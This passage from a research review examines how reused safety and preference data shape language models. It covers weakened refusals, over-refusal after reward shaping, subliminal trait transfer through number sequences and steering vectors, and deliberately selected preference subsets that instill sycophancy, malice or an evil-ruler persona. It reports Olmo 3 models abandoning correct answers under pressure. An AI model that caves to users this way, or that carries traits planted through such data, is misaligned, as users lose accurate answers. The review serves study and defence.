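| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

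Removing 5% of the pairs lowered accuracy on reasoning and mathematics by at most one point compared with ordinary DPO and kept most of the gain over the SFT checkpoint. Reward shaping made the models safest but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Olmo 3 7B complied with 98.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts after ordinary DPO, 93.2% after filtering and 80.4% after reward shaping. The results for the two smallest models are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report the best of several settings.

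Dolci weakened refusals in both the Llama and Olmo models, which learned the harmful behavior from its preference pairs despite their different pretraining. The effect was 6.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 1.2 in Olmo 3 7B and 5.3 in Olmo 3.1 32B, so it varied about as much within the Olmo family as between the two families.

Labels based on model size may have created some of the bad pairs, since Geng and colleagues had found that a larger Qwen model could be easier to jailbreak than a smaller one. Size-based labels cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-4o labelled Tülu 3's data and the increase there was even larger. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* describes an earlier experiment on OLMo 2 7B that also suggests that the labels were part of the problem. Removing the suspect pairs reduced the newly learned harmful behavior by 63%, while keeping them and swapping their labels reduced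 it by 78%.

Ai2 (2026) emphasizes that this tracing depended on open data and intermediate checkpoints. A developer who reuses only a finished model has no pairs to inspect.

### When a model cannot write its own refusals

The best reason to borrow safe answers is that a model may be unable to write its own. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SafeSteer needs a model that can already refuse, which rules out most models fresh from pretraining. Even Qwen3-8B, when explicitly told to refuse, wrote no usable refusal for 8,009 (19.9%) of López-Ávila and colleagues' prompts. Discarding those prompts would remove the cases where the model most needs training.

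Training a model on its own refusals can work poorly when those refusals are weak. After ThinkSafe, the DeepSeek 7B model still complied with 29.6% of harmful requests, compared with 8.0% after training on STAR-1's external responses. But EOPSA reached 3.9% without external responses, so a better way of eliciting and using the model's own text can close that gap.

The case for self-generation is strongest for a model that already refuses reasonably well and has abilities worth protecting. López-Ávila and colleagues' replacement of the harmless answers is good evidence that self-generation leads to fewer false refusals, and the exchange in *ThinkSafe* is good evidence that it does less damage to reasoning. Given these results, a developer can still use borrowed prompts and harm labels. The main concern with those is whether the labels fit the intended policy and whether the harmless prompts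 are similar enough to the harmful ones.

Borrowed refusals could then be used only for prompts that still lack a usable one. With repeated attempts and firmer instructions, López-Ávila and colleagues reduced the number of such prompts from 8,009 to 79. For the remaining prompts, they used generic refusals that Qwen3-8B had written for other prompts. A useful next experiment would instead use refusals that a stronger model wrote for those specific prompts, and compare harmful compliance and false refusals under the two approaches.

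## Traits that pass between models without anyone intending it

Developers who reuse safety data usually check how often the new model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. But training on another model's responses can also pass on traits that nobody thought to check for, such as a taste, a political sympathy or a readiness to give in to the user. Sometimes the training text has no visible connection to the trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. The main question for reused data is whether such traits can pass to a model with different pretraining.

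### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as the owl.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences. After 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, one owl-loving teacher wrote 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
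3. The researchers throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, learns to imitate the remaining answers through SFT. It never sees the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal, in 50 different wordings.

In the most effective setup, a student trained on about 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher answered "cat" 87% of the time.

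Cloud and colleagues found that transfer failed when teacher and student had different base models, and they attributed the failure to the two models not sharing initial weights. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) recounts one example, in which a Qwen student trained on GPT-4o's output showed almost no trace of the teacher's preference.

A simplified version of their argument goes as follows. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\delta$ to them. On a prompt $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J_x\delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the student's change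 and the teacher's is

$$\delta^{\top}\big(\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\delta\big)=\eta\,\|J_x\delta\|^2\ge 0$$

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. Suppose each model has only two weights, and acquiring the trait raised the teacher's by 0.3 and 0.1. On some number prompt, the output equals the first weight minus the second, so the teacher's output is 0.2 higher than the student's. To close the gap, the student raises its first weight and lowers its second by the same amount. Lowering the second weight moves it away from the teacher's, but the step as a whole still points toward the teacher because 0.3 − 0.1 is positive.

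The guarantee does not hold for a student with different initial weights, because its matrix is different and its weights do not correspond one by one to the teacher's. Transfer between such models may still be possible. Even when the models share initial weights, the argument does not establish how large the effect will be.

It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, but a teacher given a system prompt has the same weights as the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that covers this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They compared the teacher's internal activity with and without the instruction to love cats, and treated the average difference as a steering vector, a fixed quantity that shifts a model's behavior when added to its activity. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired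 almost none of the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added only the vector, students acquired the preference, and fine-tuning produced a closely aligned vector in them.

On this account, the cat vector makes a model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. Filtering removes the talk about cats but not the change in the numbers. A copy of the same model trained on those numbers can learn to reproduce them by adopting the vector, which also makes it love cats. A model with different pretraining represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers does not give it its own cat vector.

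They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B by measuring how much each model's own steering vectors helped it predict text that either model had written under the same traits. The vectors helped less reliably with the other model's text than with the model's own, and OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting numbers Qwen had written. Between the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3, which share their pretraining but not their post-training, each model's vectors improved its predictions of the other's text. The test is indirect because it measures prediction rather than what a student model learns.

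### Small models with different pretraining

Comparing OLMo with Qwen changes every part of pretraining at once. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the parts separately, using small Pythia and OLMo base models that exist in several versions. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it write numbers, and trained students on those numbers. Control students were trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher. The table counts a run as transfer only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. Gains are the percentage-point differences in that probability between the student and its matching control.

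| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
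| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The medians include only runs that beat the controls. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% of runs did, with a median of 2.5 points, so the typical run showed no clear transfer. Still, 774 runs between these two models beat the controls, and more than 229 would rarely have done so by chance.

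Traits can pass between differently pretrained models, though usually much more weakly than between models with the same pretraining. Shared initial weights helped a good deal in Pythia models, but in OLMo models they made no visible difference once the pretraining corpora differed, so shared initialization cannot fully explain the transfer. A preference can also pass much more strongly from one model to another than in the reverse direction.

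These results come from a wide sweep over training settings, and the strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Pythia and OLMo also have similar tokenizers, so the 14% may be too high for model families whose tokenizers split numbers differently.

Part of the signal may be simple enough for an unrelated model to use. Tang and colleagues built random sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. When teacher and student came from the same model, these sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. They did not run this test between different models, so the results don't show whether number frequencies also explain the weaker effect there.

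Cloud and colleagues' negative results may be consistent with the table. A shift of one or two points in probability is easy to miss in a count of one-word answers, and Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a clearer failure of transfer, with a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen model that had become good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. Training on these answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of another copy of the same Qwen model by 16.8 points, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family trained on the same answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

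### Low-rank training and the amount of data

Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest when these matrices were of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. If they were right, a developer who trains the whole model would run little risk of passing on traits this way.

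Later experiments contradict them. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a Pythia model after training all its weights with plain gradient descent. Feng and colleagues found that the peak disappeared once they tuned the learning rate separately for each matrix size. Full training on 25,800 sequences left the student naming cats only 3% of the time, but full training on 500,000 different sequences transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set many times did not have the same effect.

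Traits need more data to transfer under full training, but they can still transfer. Preference datasets with hundreds of thousands of responses may be large enough, particularly if one model wrote all the chosen responses. Staying close to the reference model does not protect against transfer either. When Feng and colleagues ran DPO on pairs selected to carry a hidden preference, raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer.

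Nief and colleagues also found that whether such a trait appears can depend on the system prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, so a test using only the default prompt would have missed the trait.

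### Preferences in ordinary text

Nobody aligns a model with numbers, which carry little meaning. Ordinary answers carry much more, and switching to a different model family gives far less protection against traits passing through them. Draganov and colleagues showed that a preference for a country, a religion or a politician can pass from Gemma 3's answers to everyday instructions into GPT-4.1, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. The strength of the effect varied widely with the student model and the topic. Keyword filters, a language model told exactly what to look for, and rewording by another model all failed to stop the transfer consistently.

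This transfer may not involve the same mechanism as the number experiment. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies traced it to faint cues in the text's meaning, which people and language models could often identify by reading the data. For example, one answer that the informed filter removed from a pro-British dataset listed "bin liners" among the things people forget for a party. The rewording changed this to "trash bags". A single such term is weak evidence of anything, but every model pretrained on English text has learned that "bin liners" is British usage.

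*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to reusing a preference dataset. The researchers wrote no new responses and only selected subsets of existing preference pairs that leaned very slightly toward some behavior. One subset without any Spanish text made models answer in Spanish, and others produced an animal preference or the persona of an evil ruler. The subsets had the same effects on models of different families.

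The proposed explanation is that almost every response has a tiny correlation with almost every trait, and these correlations add up. Suppose the chosen response leans toward a trait more than the rejected one does in 51% of pairs. A reader couldn't detect this from any single pair, but over 100,000 independent pairs, those favoring the trait would outnumber the rest by 2,000, more than six times the difference chance would typically produce. The explanation assumes that a response's log-probability under an instruction is approximately a product of two vectors, one for the response and one for the instruction. If different models arrange those vectors in broadly similar ways, a subset of pairs chosen with one model to strengthen a trait will also strengthen it in another.

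In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the result on Tülu 2.5's preference data. They used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. DPO on the selected pairs made that model and four others, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, more sycophantic or more malicious than DPO on a random subset did.

In both studies, someone chose the pairs on purpose. But every preference dataset is a selection, usually made by a language model that grades or filters. It is an open question whether an ordinary grader's leanings ever build up this way by accident, and the question applies to borrowed labels as much as to borrowed responses.

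In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report finding 6,575 small, ordinary-looking SFT datasets that each change a model's behavior in a way unrelated to their content. Training on everyday questions and answers, for example, led one model to apologize repeatedly when criticized. The search used only Qwen3-1.7B, yet 72% of the datasets raised the same behavior in all five other models tested, two from the Llama family and three larger Qwen models. More than 90% worked on the Llama models.

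The effect transferred to all five models for 84% of the datasets whose effect language models had guessed from reading them, compared with 53% of those whose effect no model had guessed. This is roughly what one would expect if traits carried by meaning are easier both to notice and to pass between model families. The collection doesn't show how common side effects are in normal data, because the researchers went looking for them. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the training.

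### An accident in Olmo 3's preference data

Preference data can spread a trait unintentionally, as Olmo 3's Instruct data did by making models more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. Blank and colleagues asked factual questions that every tested model answers correctly, objected to the answer in 11 different ways, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. Olmo 3 7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The same data also made the Llama-based Tülu 3 checkpoint more likely to abandon correct answers, and Blank and colleagues traced the problem to the models that wrote the preference pairs.

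Most of the rise came from the pairs that prefer Qwen3 32B's response to Qwen3 0.6B's. The larger Qwen model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone raised Olmo 3's rate to 35%, and DPO on the same pairs with the labels swapped lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 runs with pairs from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate ($R^2=0.76$). The logarithm is zero when both source models give in equally often, which resembles Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO, where any habit equally common on both sides cancels out.

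The pairs contain no obvious source of the trait. Only 11 of about 260,000 involve a user correcting a fact, and none of those shows the model giving in to the user. A language model that scored all the pairs labeled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a tracing method ranked as most suspicious did not help, although the same method had worked well against harmful compliance in OLMo 2.

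It is not known how the trait is transmitted. The larger Qwen model also follows instructions better, and some of the objections were instructions, such as a demand to admit the mistake. Students may have learned to follow instructions even when they should have stood firm. If so, the trait is an unwanted side effect of something the pairs were meant to teach, and a student's pretraining would do little to prevent it.

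### Choosing and checking a source

The evidence from the number experiments favors using data from a model with different pretraining, since traits that depend on shared weights mostly don't transfer. This is an argument against self-generated safety data. When a model writes refusals under an instruction to refuse and then trains on them without the instruction, the setup is the same as in the owl experiment. Any bad habit that the instruction brings out is then passed on under the conditions most favorable to transfer. No study has yet compared this risk with the benefit of fewer false refusals.

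Switching to a different model family does little to stop traits carried in the meaning or style of the text, so how the source models behave matters more than which family they come from. For preference pairs, Blank and colleagues recommend choosing source models with similar rates of sycophancy, or using a large pool of models with a judge. The half of Olmo 3's data that used a judge increased sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did. Developers could compare source models in the same way on any other behavior they can measure.

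Reading a dataset is a poor way to predict which behaviors it will induce. In a study by Ye and colleagues, machine-learning researchers correctly picked the induced behavior in 63% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The best language model did so in 86%. Testing the trained model is more direct, but the tests should also cover related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on the output of teachers from the same model, and in about three quarters of cases some other trait rose more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher's fondness for emerald could show up in the student mainly as a fondness for green. A control run on comparable data from another source is also necessary, because some of a model's leanings come from its pretraining rather than the dataset being tested.

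Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, can find a trait in a dataset without being told what to look for. It searches for the system prompt that would best explain the data. It first learns a string of artificial tokens that helps a frozen model predict the data, then prompts the model to describe that string in words, and keeps the sentences that explain the data best. On number sequences from teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the animal. The method also found the animal in data that had barely changed a Llama student model, so a trait in a dataset can go unnoticed until someone trains a more susceptible model on it.

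For almost every student model, at least one of three searches on the selected Tülu 2.5 pairs recovered a prompt describing the hidden trait, while searches on random pairs almost always recovered generic prompts. But the recovered prompts can include invented details, such as an irrelevant warning about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues also tested the method only on datasets built to contain a trait. A single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, which in ordinary preference data could well be the helpfulness the pairs were meant to teach.
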